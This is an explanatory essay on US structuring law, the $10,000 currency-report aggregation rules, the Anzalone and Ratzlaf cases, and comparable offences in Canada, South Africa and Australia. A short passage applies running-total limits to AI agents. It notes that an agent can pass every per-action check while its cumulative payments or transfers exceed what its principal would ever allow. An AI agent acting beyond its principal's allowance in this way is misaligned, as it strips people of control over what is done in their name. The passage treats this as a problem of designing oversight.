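# Transaction structuring, aggregation rules and velocity limits, and what they offer for limiting AI agents

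## What a limit on a running total consists of

Transaction structuring means arranging transactions to evade a reporting requirement, typically by splitting a large sum into smaller ones. Lawmakers responded with aggregation rules, which require a bank to treat several transactions as one when checking them against a threshold. Card issuers and payment firms, which are more often concerned with theft than hidden money, use velocity limits, which cap the number or total value of payments within a set period. Aggregation rules and velocity limits both place a limit on a running total.

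### Why the law watches cash at the bank counter

The oldest of these rules are part of the law against money laundering, which means making criminal proceeds appear to come from lawful activity. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the joint body of US bank regulators, divides laundering into three steps in the *Introduction* to its manual for bank examiners. In placement, the launderer brings the money into the financial system. In layering, they move it around, for instance by wire through a string of accounts, until the trail is hard to follow. In integration, they put it into a respectable form, such as a house or securities, with a plausible story of where it came from.

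The manual describes placement as the "first and most vulnerable" step, and the reason is that cash has to be physically handled. Buyers and sellers of illegal goods like cash because payment is immediate, everyone accepts it and it is relatively anonymous, according to the Department of the Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026). Criminal organizations therefore accumulate banknotes that they have to move, often using couriers who drive or fly around the country to collect them. They can smuggle the notes abroad, mix them with the takings of a business that handles a lot of cash, or deposit them in a bank. At the bank, somebody has to hand over the money, and a teller or a machine counts it. Once the deposit clears, it is one ledger entry among millions, and the money can be sent to another country the same day.

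### The Bank Secrecy Act and its two reports

Congress put a control at that point in 1970 with the Currency and Foreign Transactions Reporting Act, soon known as the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA). Despite the word "secrecy" in its name, the Act requires banks to report large cash transactions, identify the people who conduct them and keep records from which an investigator can later reconstruct what happened, according to the *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN is the Treasury bureau that writes the rules under the Act and keeps the reports. It was created in 1990, according to its own timeline, and it leaves the examination of banks largely to the bank regulators.

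The Act itself sets no dollar threshold. It directed the Treasury to require reports that would be highly useful to investigators, and in 1972 the Treasury chose $10,000, which no one has since adjusted for inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that an increase was under consideration, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The reporting requirement itself survived a legal challenge decades ago. Soon after the Act passed, bank customers, a large bank, a trade association and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged it, arguing among other things that currency reporting was an unreasonable search. The Supreme Court rejected their arguments in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974),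 as James Freis recounted in a speech as director of FinCEN.

Banks now file two main reports under the Bank Secrecy Act. They file a currency transaction report (CTR) when a person's cash in or cash out exceeds $10,000 in one business day. The bank has 15 days to file and must record both the individual at the counter and anyone that individual is acting for. It must file whether or not it suspects anything, so a pensioner who withdraws $11,000 to buy a used car triggers a CTR even if the teller has known her for thirty years. Some customers are exempt, such as other banks, government agencies and certain businesses, but GAO still counted roughly 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. CTRs make up about three quarters of all filings under the Act.

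Unlike a CTR, a suspicious activity report (SAR) depends on suspicion as well as the amount. The eCFR's *§ 1020.320 Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires one when a transaction "involves or aggregates" at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that it involves criminal money, is meant to evade the reporting rules, or makes no sense for the customer and has no reasonable explanation that the bank can find. The form of payment doesn't matter, so a $6,000 wire transfer can require a SAR even though it could never trigger a CTR, which covers only cash. The bank has 30 days to file after detecting the facts, or 60 if it cannot yet name a suspect, and it may not tell the customer that the report exists.

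A computer with good records can decide whether to file a currency transaction report (CTR), but deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) takes human judgment, or at least a system that imitates it.

### Five settings

The computer needs a running total for the CTR. Five settings define any limit on a running total: what it counts, whose transactions it adds together, over what period, up to what amount, and what happens when the total exceeds that amount. The aggregation rule that banks follow, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, is short and illustrates most of these settings.

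The reporting rule counts only currency, meaning coins and paper money. The currency chapter of the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* includes cash deposits, withdrawals, loan payments, exchanges of small notes for large ones and cash loaded onto prepaid cards. A check for $50,000 adds nothing to the total. The rule totals cash in and cash out separately, so someone who pays in $6,000 and takes out $6,000 on the same day has two totals of $6,000, and neither triggers a report.

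The identity key, which may be a person, an account, a card or a device, determines whose transactions the bank adds together. The CTR rule uses the person and covers transactions "by or on behalf of" anyone, so the bank keeps one total for whoever hands over the cash and another for whoever owns it. All of the bank's domestic branches count as one institution. The rule requires the bank to combine transactions only if it knows they belong together, which depends on its ability to recognize the same person a second time.

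The period, or window, is one business day. The threshold is "more than $10,000", so a deposit of exactly $10,000 does not meet it. The consequence of meeting the threshold is a report.

In symbols, let aᵢ be the amount of transaction i and tᵢ the time at which it takes place. The total for key k at time t, with window W, is

Sₖ(t) = Σ aᵢ, over every transaction i booked to k with t − W < tᵢ ≤ t,

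and a transaction crosses the limit when Sₖ(t) > T, where T is the threshold. For the CTR, T is $10,000 and the window reaches back to the start of the current business day, so the count begins again from zero each morning. Other limits use a window that slides along with the clock.

Because the amounts are all positive, merging two keys or lengthening the window can raise a total but never lower it. A coarser key or a longer window therefore catches everything the old setting caught and more, including many innocent people. Suppose the Treasury kept the $10,000 threshold but lengthened the window from one day to fifteen. A corner shop that banks $700 a day would deposit $10,500 in fifteen days, so it would exceed the threshold about every two weeks. Anyone who lengthens the window therefore has to reconsider the threshold.

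Under this formula, the limit bounds the amount per key and per window, but not the sum across several keys or several windows. Most of the history of these rules consists of attempts to deal with one of those two sums.

### Three deposits of $4,000

Suppose a customer makes three cash deposits of $4,000 on the same Tuesday, each at a different branch of a bank. No single deposit is large enough to be reportable, but the running total rises from $4,000 to $8,000 and then to $12,000. Because the third deposit takes the total over $10,000, the bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) with FinCEN that treats the three deposits as one transaction. The table shows how the result changes with a different key, window or set of days, using the same deposit amounts and threshold.

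| Deposits of $4,000 each | Key | Window | Highest total | Over $10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on Tuesday, one account | Person | Business day | $12,000 | Yes |
| All on Tuesday, three accounts | Account | Business day | $4,000 | No |
| All on Tuesday, three accounts | Person | Business day | $12,000 | Yes |
| Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday | Person | Business day | $4,000 | No |
| Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday | Person | 15 days | $12,000 | Yes |
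| Friday night, Saturday, Sunday | Person | Business day | $12,000 | Yes |

The account key in the second row is hypothetical. Under the law, the total is kept per person across accounts, even where some of the money belongs to someone else. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives the example of an individual who deposits $5,000 into a personal account and, later the same day, $6,000 into an employer's account. A bank that knows of both deposits must report $11,000. The second of the two person keys combines deposits that different people make for the same person or firm. If three employees each bring in $4,000 for one firm, none of them has a total above $4,000, but the firm's total is $12,000.

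The key is harder to settle when companies are involved. Suppose one woman owns two companies, and their employees bring in $8,000 in cash for one and $4,000 for the other. The guidance presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent persons, so the bank keeps two totals and files no report. If the bank knows that the companies share premises and staff, or that one repeatedly pays the other's bills, it may conclude that they are not independent, and from then on it adds their cash together. Whether the same $12,000 counts as one total or two therefore depends on what the bank knows about the companies.

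Under the CTR rule, deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday count as received on the next business day, so all three in the last row of the table count as Monday deposits.

Deposits on three successive weekdays produce no CTR, and the 15-day window in the fifth row is not part of that rule. But banks use such windows in their own monitoring. The chapter on suspicious activity in the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* mentions rolling 30-day reports and reports that pick out cash transactions of around $3,000 that add up to, for example, $30,000 over 15 days. It warns that a filter that flags only daily totals above $10,000 may miss structuring, because people who split cash often stay slightly below that amount. When one of these longer-period totals stands out, an employee investigates and decides whether the activity is suspicious.

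The employee needs more than the total to tell whether a customer is breaking the law. A customer who spreads $12,000 over three days to avoid a CTR commits the crime of structuring, while a market trader who happens to take in $4,000 a day does nothing wrong, yet both leave identical figures in the bank's books. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the bank regulators, transactions at or near $10,000 do not by themselves oblige a bank to file a SAR. The bank must file if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade the CTR requirement.

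### Reporting thresholds and blocking limits

The $10,000 line in the example is a reporting threshold, a total above which the bank must file a report but the deposit still goes through. A blocking limit, such as the daily cap on cash machine withdrawals, is a total above which the bank refuses the transaction or asks for further approval.

A blocking limit uses nearly the same arithmetic as a reporting rule, but the system must do the calculation before it approves a payment. It tests whether the existing total plus the new amount a would exceed T, and a refused payment never enters the total. The system therefore needs an up-to-date total at every place where the customer can pay. If two cash machines each consult a balance that is a minute old, both may approve a withdrawal and together exceed the limit. By contrast, a bank has 15 days to file a CTR, so it can collect the day's records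 from all its branches overnight and then add them up.

Mistakes also affect different people under a reporting limit than under a blocking limit. When a bank wrongly adds together the cash of two strangers for a CTR, FinCEN receives a useless form and the strangers notice nothing. With the same error in a blocking limit, a customer's card is declined at the till. This is a strong argument for reporting wherever most large transactions are lawful, as large cash transactions appear to be. About 60 percent of the CTRs in GAO's ten-year sample involved businesses, including grocery stores and gas stations, which routinely bank a lot of cash.

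When a limit triggers a report instead of a block, any response comes later. The Department of the Treasury describes funnel accounts, into which several people pay cash, often in different parts of the country, for someone else to withdraw or send on. Each deposit can look legitimate to the branch that takes it. The pattern shows only when someone adds the deposits up, and by then the money has generally left the account. A report filed afterwards may still help investigators find the people involved, but it does not bring the money back. A blocking limit with the right key and window would have stopped the flow at T, but it would also have stopped every honest customer with the same totals.

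An AI agent pursues a goal by taking actions, such as making payments or calling other software, without approval of each step. It raises the same problem, because a check that examines one action at a time can pass every purchase, message or file transfer as harmless even when the person the agent works for would never have allowed the total. To limit the total, the operator has to choose what to count, whose actions to add together, what period to cover, how much to allow, and whether reaching the limit stops the agent or is only recorded.

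## How splitting cash transactions became a crime, 1970 to 1994

For the first sixteen years of the Bank Secrecy Act, no federal law expressly forbade customers to split their cash into amounts too small to report. After the Treasury set the reporting threshold at $10,000 in 1972, a person with cash to hide could buy several cashier's checks, each for a little less than that amount. Prosecutors charged some of these customers under general laws against concealment, but the federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the customers had committed a crime.

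### A duty that only the bank had

The gap arose because the Treasury chose, when it wrote the reporting rule, to require a report only from the bank. The Act also allowed it to require one from "any other participant in the transaction", which would have included the customer. The customer therefore had no duty to report, although a bank that deliberately failed to report broke the law.

To charge customers, prosecutors combined two general federal criminal provisions. One punishes anyone who conceals a material fact from a federal agency by a trick or scheme. The other punishes anyone who causes an act that would be a crime if they or another person performed it directly. On this theory, a customer who tricked a bank into not filing was guilty of the failure to file, even if the bank was innocent. *Carlos Lafaurie, Petitioner v. United States of America* (1988), a Department of Justice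 brief to the Supreme Court, supported the theory with a case from 1937. In that case, the Court upheld the conviction of a bank teller who had held back deposit slips, so that a bookkeeper unknowingly made false entries in the bank's ledger.

Some courts accepted this. In 1983 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, upheld the conviction of a defendant who had used about $185,200 in cash to buy some twenty-one cashier's checks, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994). Each check was for less than $10,000, and some were under false names.

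The First Circuit, the appeals court in Boston, took the opposite view in *United States v. Anzalone* (1985). On November 13, 1980, Anzalone bought three checks for $8,500 each from the Haymarket Cooperative Bank, one at its East Boston branch and two from different tellers at another branch. Between November 18 and December 1 he bought nine more, for $75,000 in all. The checks paid for bonds for the wife and mother of a public official. The bank filed no reports, and prosecutors charged Anzalone but not the bank. The court reversed his conviction because it found nothing in the Act, the regulations or their history that made splitting a transaction illegal for a customer, so punishing him would violate the constitutional requirement of fair warning. The judges noted that the Treasury had known of flaws in its rules since 1975 and had revised them in 1980 without dealing with split transactions.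 They wrote that if the government wanted customers to report such transactions, it should "require so in plain language".

One judge agreed with the result but had doubts about the first three checks. Anzalone bought them at one bank on one day for a total of more than $10,000, so the bank arguably had a duty to report and he had hidden that duty by splitting the purchase. With the later checks, he had only prevented a duty from arising. The judge could not accept that someone who bought an $8,500 check on Monday and another on Tuesday should go to jail "for not buying them both on Monday".

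GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (1986) reported that by June 1986, splitting cash transactions could be a crime in one part of the country and lawful in another. This mattered to prosecutors because money laundering was not yet a crime in itself, so they relied on the reporting rules to punish launderers. In several regions, a launderer could avoid those rules by making more trips to the bank.

### The three prohibitions in section 5324

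Congress responded in October 1986 with the Money Laundering Control Act, part of a larger anti-drug law. The act made money laundering a crime and added section 5324 to Title 31 of the United States Code. The section took effect in January 1987, and its current version, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, forbids three kinds of conduct when a person's purpose is to evade the reporting requirements.

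The first prohibition is against causing or trying to cause a bank not to file a required report. It covers purchases like Anzalone's on November 13, where the bank would have had to file if it had added the checks together. The second is against causing or trying to cause a bank to file a report with a material omission or misstatement. A customer who deposits $50,000 for somebody else and claims the money is their own, to keep the real owner's name off the form, would violate the second prohibition.

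The third is structuring a transaction with one or more banks, attempting to do so, or helping someone else do so. This applies even if no bank ever had a duty to report. A Senate Judiciary Committee report that the Supreme Court later quoted gave the example of someone who turns $18,000 in cash into two $9,000 cashier's checks, at two banks or on two days, so that no bank will file a report. That person could face criminal liability, but someone who made the same purchases for any other reason would not. Someone who split $2,000 into four lots of $500 would not be liable either, because the whole sum would not have been reportable.

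A person who violates section 5324 faces up to five years in prison, a fine or both. The maximum rises to ten years, with a doubled fine, if the person was also violating another federal law or acted as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a twelve-month period. That $100,000 total is counted over a much longer period than the CTR total, which covers one business day. Congress has since extended section 5324 to large cash payments to ordinary businesses, to cash carried across the border and to some recordkeeping duties.

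### The definition of structuring

The 1986 law did not define "structure", and banks asked the Treasury what it meant. The Treasury answered with a regulation that took effect in February 1989, and the Office of Regulatory Activities sent it to savings institutions in *Treasury Clarifies Currency Reporting Rules and Defines "Structuring"* (1989). Under the regulation, a person structures by conducting or attempting one or more cash transactions "in any amount", at one or more financial institutions, on one or more days and in any manner, for the purpose of evading the CTR requirement. The person may act alone, with others or on behalf of others. FinCEN still used this definition in its October 2025 guidance.

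The definition fixes only one of the five settings of a running total, namely that it counts cash. It has no time window, no minimum for each transaction and no restriction to a single bank. It relies on the customer's purpose where the reporting rule relies on those settings.

The Treasury listed conduct it considered characteristic of structuring. A customer who learns that the bank intends to file a report may ask for some of the cash back, to bring the deposit down to $10,000 or less. A customer may also make one deposit before the bank's business day changes over at 2 p.m. and a second just after, or deposit $8,000 on each of four days and on the fifth order the bank to wire the $32,000 abroad. None of this proves structuring by itself. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, which is guidance for bank examiners, warns against assuming that a customer has structured merely because they deposit $9,900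 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. The bank should look at the account's history and what it knows of the customer.

Bank employees worried that answering a customer's questions might count as the offence of assisting structuring. The Treasury replied that a teller may explain the $10,000 rule and the ban on structuring but may not advise a customer how to get around them. A bank that suspects structuring and deliberately avoids finding out more can be liable, because the law treats this "willful blindness" as knowledge. The definition of structuring did not require banks to build systems that add up cash over several days, although a bank that came to suspect structuring was supposed to tell the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

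### Waldemar Ratzlaf's gambling debt

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 debt in an evening of blackjack at the High Sierra Casino in Reno, Nevada, which gave him a week to pay. On the due date he returned with $100,000 in cash and said he wanted no written report of the payment. A casino official told him the casino had to report cash transactions over $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check for the full amount without a report. The casino then provided a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks.

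Ratzlaf learned at the bank that banks also had to report large cash transactions. He and his wife went from bank to bank, buying checks for $9,500 each. At some banks they tried to buy two, one for each of them, and cancelled when the bank said it would have to file a report. Ratzlaf returned to the casino and paid off $76,000 of the debt, the value of eight checks. A few weeks later he gave cash to three other people to buy more checks, and he and his wife bought another five within a week.

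Prosecutors charged Ratzlaf with structuring. The trial judge told the jury that the government had to prove he knew of the banks' duty to report and had tried to evade it, but not that he knew structuring was illegal. The jury convicted him, and he received a fine and a prison sentence. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction, agreeing with nine other appeals courts that the government did not have to prove a defendant knew structuring was illegal. Only the First Circuit had disagreed, in a 1993 case involving property partners who wanted to hide cash from one partner's spouse.

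The Supreme Court reversed the conviction on January 11, 1994, by five votes to four. The dispute arose because Congress had divided the offence between two sections. Section 5324 prohibited structuring to evade a report, while section 5322 set the penalty for anyone "willfully violating" the reporting laws. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reasoned that the word "willfully" would add nothing if a purpose of evading the report were enough to convict. In cases about related reporting duties, lower courts had also read the word as requiring a purpose to disobey the law. The government therefore had to prove that Ratzlaf knew his structuring was illegal.

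The government replied that nobody structures innocently, so intending to evade a report was bad enough in itself. Ginsburg gave several counterexamples. A small business owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, because she knows the IRS can see the reports and wants to reduce the risk of an audit. Other people might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to conceal their wealth from a former spouse. Ginsburg also cited an 1873 Supreme Court decision about a two-cent tax on checks for $20 or more. The Court had considered it legal for a person who owed $20 to avoid the tax by paying with two $10 checks.

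Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, answered that "willfully" normally requires people to know what they are doing, but not that it is a crime. He explained that the neighboring provisions seemed to demand more because the defendant in those cases also had the duty to report, so anyone who knew of the duty also knew that ignoring it was illegal. In a structuring case, the bank has the duty but the customer is on trial, and a customer can know that the bank must report large cash transactions without knowing that it is illegal to split one to avoid the report.

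Blackmun also rejected the comparison with tax. Tax law is full of thresholds that Congress expects people to arrange their affairs around, whereas a customer who evades a cash report deprives the government of all the information the report exists to provide. He doubted that the law would reach a business owner with legitimate reasons for frequent deposits. He warned that prosecuting structuring would now be difficult or impossible in most cases, and that Ratzlaf would be "laughing all the way to the bank". Ginsburg thought this warning exaggerated, since a jury may infer what defendants knew from how they behaved.

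Blackmun had the better evidence of what Congress intended. The Senate committee had said it wanted to write the Eleventh Circuit's 1983 decision into law, and that decision required only that a defendant know of the reporting rule and intend to prevent the report. But Ginsburg's concern about fair notice had some basis. In 1988 the Treasury proposed requiring banks to tell cash customers about the ban in section 5324, but it withdrew the proposal in 1989. A customer could therefore learn about the $10,000 rule from a teller without learning that deliberately staying under it was a crime.

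### The amendment of September 1994

The ruling immediately hurt pending prosecutions, according to *Structuring*, a section of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors. Where the investigation had already closed, agents had generally not collected evidence that the defendant knew structuring was illegal, and prosecutors had to drop many of these cases. The decision also applied retroactively, so people already convicted began asking courts to overturn their convictions.

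Congress took eight months to reverse the effect of *Ratzlaf*. An amendment effective September 23, 1994, gave section 5324 its own penalty clause without the word "willfully". Prosecutors now have to prove that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the reporting requirement, which in practice means proving that the defendant knew about the requirement. They no longer have to prove that the defendant knew structuring was a crime. Ratzlaf's jury instruction and conviction would both be correct under the present law.

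### Lawful money and the case for the statute

The amendment settled what prosecutors must prove but did not resolve a more basic objection, which is that a person can earn money lawfully, pay the tax on it and still commit a felony by how they take it to the bank. The government never asserted that Ratzlaf's cash came from crime, although it did tell the Court that he had repeatedly failed to report gambling income. Ginsburg's business owner is worse off than she was under *Ratzlaf*. The government conceded in that case that, on its reading of the law, it could prosecute her unless she had a special exemption, and Congress has since adopted that reading.

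Defenders of the statute can answer that the government loses information even when the money is clean. Investigators use the reports to find cash they don't already know about, and without a report they cannot tell a grocer's cash from a drug dealer's. If customers could lawfully avoid the reports by splitting their deposits, those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to do so. The Department of Justice (2018) made a similar argument to Congress, testifying that criminals look for weaknesses in the financial system and that the reporting laws help prosecutors take the profit out of crime. On this view, the harm done by money laundering and the drug trade is great enough to justify some loss of privacy in how people handle their own cash.

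A narrower law could punish splitting only when the cash comes from crime. That would protect Ginsburg's business owner, but prosecutors would have to prove where the money came from, which is harder without a report. It would also overlap with the laundering offence that Congress created in the same Act. The enforcement argument for a broad offence is therefore strong, but it is a weaker justification for imprisoning someone whose report would have been no use to investigators. Requiring a purpose to evade does not solve that problem, because someone who fears burglars and splits a deposit to prevent a report has the purpose that the statute forbids. The same objection applies to civil forfeiture, which lets the government take structured money without convicting its owner.

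### Offences in Canada, South Africa and Australia

Other countries have also made it a crime to avoid a report, whether or not the money came from crime, but they define the conduct differently. Canada added its offence in June 2023. In February 2024, a witness told a parliamentary committee that the offence was meant for people who, for example, deposit $9,900 at a time over several days or at several institutions (openparliament.ca, 2024).

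Under the Government of Canada's *Proceeds of Crime (Money Laundering) and Terrorist Financing Act* (2026), structuring requires a series of transactions that would have been reportable as a single transaction, and an intent that the institution will not report. An American who has $12,000, deposits $9,900 and keeps the rest at home to avoid a report meets the Treasury's definition of structuring with one deposit. The Canadian offence does not seem to cover this, because one deposit is not a series. It is broader than the American offence in other respects, covering virtual currency, international electronic transfers and now certain payouts, such as slot jackpots, as well as cash. The maximum prison term is five years, as in the basic American offence. The 2023 version of the Act set no maximum fine, but the current version sets one of 2.5 million Canadian dollars for the more serious form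 of prosecution.

South Africa's law explicitly covers mixed motives. Acts Online's *Financial Intelligence Centre Act, 2001* (2001), in the version in force since December 2022, makes it an offence to conduct two or more transactions with the purpose, "in whole or in part", of avoiding a reporting duty. A shopkeeper who banks the takings every day partly for safety and partly to avoid reports would be guilty. The American statute has only "for the purpose of evading", which leaves more room to argue about a customer with two reasons.

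Australia's Financial Transaction Reports Act of 1988 already made it an offence to conduct transactions to avoid reporting requirements (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023). The present counterpart is section 142 of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act of 2006. It concerns reports of "threshold transactions", according to its title as given in Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 142 Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Act*. Australian law treats reports of international transfers separately, whereas Canada's single offence covers both kinds of report.

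### Convictions in 2026

Structuring is one of the crimes that US banks most often report as suspected, according to the FFIEC, but convictions appear to be rare by comparison. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (2009), a reference page from the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research center at Syracuse University, lists four convictions under section 5324 in fiscal year 2026 across all federal agencies. The page pairs the statute's 2009 text with current counts. TRAC does not give the number of prosecutions or state how many months of the year the figure covers. It also does not state whether the figure includes defendants whose main charge was another crime, such as money laundering or drug trafficking. If it leaves them out, the number of people convicted of structuring could be considerably higher than four.

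## Which transactions are added together: the aggregation rules since 1987

Section 5324 lets the government punish a customer who splits a transaction, but someone first has to notice that the pieces are related. In 1987, the year the section took effect, the Treasury required banks and other financial institutions to add related cash transactions together before deciding whether to file a currency transaction report (CTR). According to GAO, the Treasury wanted to catch transactions that customers had split to avoid a report. Under this rule, the three $8,500 checks that Anzalone bought at two branches of one bank on the same day would have counted as a single $25,500 purchase, provided the bank knew he had bought them all.

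### How a bank adds up a day's cash

To apply the rule, a bank adds up the day's cash transactions from all its domestic branches and from other sources, such as cash machines and some armored car deliveries. The text in eCFR also covers any facility, "wherever located", that keeps records of the domestic branches' transactions, so records stored abroad are still covered.

Because weekend deposits count as Monday's, the rule can push an honest customer over the threshold. Suppose a restaurant puts $3,000 in the night deposit box each night from Friday to Sunday and gives a teller another $3,000 on Monday. The bank must report $12,000, although the restaurant never deposited more than $3,000 in a day.

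The bank keeps one total for the person who hands over or collects the cash (the "conductor") and another for the person or firm the conductor acts for (the "beneficiary").

Sometimes only one of these totals exceeds $10,000. In FinCEN's example of the employee who deposits $5,000 personally and $6,000 for an employer, it is the employee's total as conductor. FinCEN expects the bank to name both the employee and the employer as beneficiaries on the report. The employer therefore appears in FinCEN's database partly because the employee made a personal deposit on the same day.

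### What an institution knows

The rule applies only when the bank "has knowledge" that transactions belong together, but it does not define knowledge. This is a problem because a bank's information is spread across many employees and records. If a woman gives $6,000 to each of two tellers at different branches, neither teller may know about the other deposit, even though the bank's computer has recorded both under her name.

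A separate rule deals with this problem for casinos. FindLaw's *§ 31.1021.313 Aggregation* treats a casino as knowing whatever any owner, partner, officer, director or employee knows while acting within the scope of their job. This includes what they learn from examining books, logs and computer records that the casino keeps by law or in the ordinary course of business. The casino adds up cash over a "gaming day", which for a casino that never closes is the 24-hour period it uses for its accounts.

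The casino rule makes it hard for a casino to claim it did not know the total when a cashier or an accountant has seen it. But the rule refers to knowledge from examining the records and does not expressly require anyone to examine them, so a casino could still try to argue that it did not know about two chip purchases in a log that nobody had read.

### Seven thousand dollars at each of two agents

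Money transmitters send money for customers who often have no account with them, and commonly take in cash through agents such as local shops. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003) answered an inquiry about a transmitter whose customer gave $7,000 in cash to each of two agents on the same day, to be sent to the same person. FinCEN ruled that an institution includes its agents as well as its branches, so the transmitter, which knew about both transactions, had to file a report on $14,000. The agents did not have to file because neither knew about the other's transaction.

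The inquiry also covered the case where the customer sends the money to two different people. FinCEN answered that this made no difference to the report on cash in, because the same customer had handed over $14,000. It could affect the report on cash out, which an agent must file if one recipient collects $14,000 in cash, but two recipients who collect $7,000 each would both stay below the threshold.

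If the customer had instead gone to two competing transmitters, each would have received $7,000 and neither would have had to file. A customer who used two firms to avoid a report could still be guilty of structuring.

### Companies with a common owner

Deciding whose cash to add together is harder for a bank when one person owns several companies. FinCEN's ruling *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001) dealt with "Mr. Smith", the main owner of three businesses that sold and serviced cash machines. Each had its own tax number and its own account at the same bank. Their employees withdrew cash throughout the day, and when one account ran short, money from the others covered the withdrawal. The payroll for all three businesses came out of a single account.

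FinCEN replied that common ownership alone does not require a bank to add companies' cash together. The bank may have to if there are also signs that the companies do not operate independently, for example if a company's account pays the owner's personal bills. FinCEN concluded that Mr. Smith's businesses were not independent and told the bank to treat their withdrawals as made by or on behalf of one person.

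Banks then asked for guidance that went beyond Mr. Smith's circumstances, and FinCEN issued it in 2012. The guidance presumes that separately incorporated businesses are separate persons, but the facts can rebut that presumption. The bank decides whether they do, using information it obtains in the ordinary course of business. FinCEN declined to give a formula, writing that there were "no universal rules applicable to any situation".

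In FinCEN's example, a bank knows that Company A and Company B have the same owner and address and continually mix their funds, and it has already decided that they are not independent. On one day, an employee of Company A deposits $6,000 into Company A's account, and an employee of Company B deposits $5,000 into Company B's account. Neither employee's deposits nor either company's exceed $10,000, but the bank should report the $11,000 total and list both companies.

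The weakness of the presumption is that an owner can divide $20,000 of daily cash among three companies without triggering a CTR, even if the bank knows who owns them, as long as the companies have separate staff, premises and accounts. The bank must still file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if it suspects that the owner is trying to evade the reporting rules, as FinCEN reminded the bank in 2001. But adding up all the cash under one owner would combine the takings of a restaurant and a laundromat that have nothing else in common, and investigators would learn little from the report about where any of the money came from.

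### Taking names below $10,000

Totaling transactions by conductor is usually harder than totaling them by beneficiary. A bank's ledger shows every deposit into a customer's account, but not who made each one. When a stranger deposits $4,000 into someone else's account, the teller cannot tell whether the same person has already visited another branch or will come back in the afternoon. If the teller doesn't take a name, the bank may be unable to connect the deposits later.

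GAO found that some banks collected the conductor's details for every cash transaction, some started at a low amount such as $500, and some did so only above $10,000. One large bank said it started at $500 because it believed the aggregation rule required this, although it often collected information that never led to a CTR. Three other large banks read the same rule and guidance differently and did not collect these details for transactions below $10,000. GAO interviewed only 13 deposit-taking institutions, chosen for their variety, so its findings do not show how common each policy is.

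FinCEN lets a bank tick a box marked "aggregate transactions" on its report if the bank did not identify any of the people who conducted the transactions, each transaction was below $10,000 and at least one took place with a teller. The report then shows whose account received the money but not who brought it in.

A knowledge test can therefore favor a bank that asks fewer questions. If a man pays $4,000 into each of three unrelated people's accounts, a bank that records names from $500 upward can find his $12,000 total and must report it. A bank that takes no names below $10,000 may see only three small deposits for three customers and have nothing to report. But requiring every bank to identify everyone who hands over cash would be expensive, and it would mean collecting information about many people whose transactions never come near the threshold.

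Representatives of two banks suggested to GAO that the Treasury drop the conductor's total and keep only the beneficiary's. This would spare banks much of the work of identifying people who are not their customers, but it would also remove the only total that triggers a report on the man in the example, because no single beneficiary receives more than $4,000 from him. FinCEN officials told GAO that they were asking for views on whether both totals were useful.

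### Reports that name hundreds of people

The rule can also combine too many transactions. The CTR form has room for up to 999 people involved in a transaction, and one large bank told GAO that it had seen reports with more than 750 parties. A company with hundreds of shops that each send a different employee to the bank could produce such a report. The bank splits these reports by region so that it can record all the details.

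Officials from some federal agencies, and from more than half of the state and local agencies that GAO interviewed, said that large combined reports can be hard to review and are not necessarily useful. Officials at Customs and Border Protection and at a federal center that supports investigations of organized crime said that the reports may combine unrelated transactions, which makes it difficult to trace the money.

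GAO found that law enforcement agencies opened reports with many parties more often than others, but it warned against concluding that these reports were more useful. A report with 750 names matches more searches than a report with one, so investigators may open it simply because it keeps appearing in their results.

Many financial institutions also told GAO that aggregation required more staff time and more spending on computer systems. Some had trouble tracking cash by location for a company with many sites, or by business name for a single owner who trades under several names. GAO recommended that FinCEN simplify and clarify the requirements, and FinCEN agreed. Congress had already told the Treasury to review the subject by January 2022, but the review was still under way in May 2024.

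In August 2026, the main sentence of the rule was still the one that FinCEN had quoted to Mr. Smith's bank in 2001. The Treasury was considering a higher threshold in September 2026, which would leave fewer totals to report. PYMNTS wrote that the Treasury might also consider how long a bank has known a customer. Neither change would by itself settle when a bank should ask for a name or when it should treat two companies as one.

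### Canada's 24-hour rule

Canada adds transactions together over 24 hours instead of a business day. Canadian institutions report to the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre of Canada (FINTRAC), the national financial intelligence agency. In guidance it drafted, FINTRAC (2023) tells them to combine transactions that total C$10,000 or more within 24 consecutive hours and have the same conductor, the same beneficiary or the same third party behind them.

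Canada's threshold includes the exact figure, so two payments of $5,000 on the same day reach it, as Lexpert's *Obligations of reporting entities under FINTRAC guidance* illustrates. In the United States, two deposits of $5,000 would fall just short. Institutions in both countries have 15 days to report large cash transactions.

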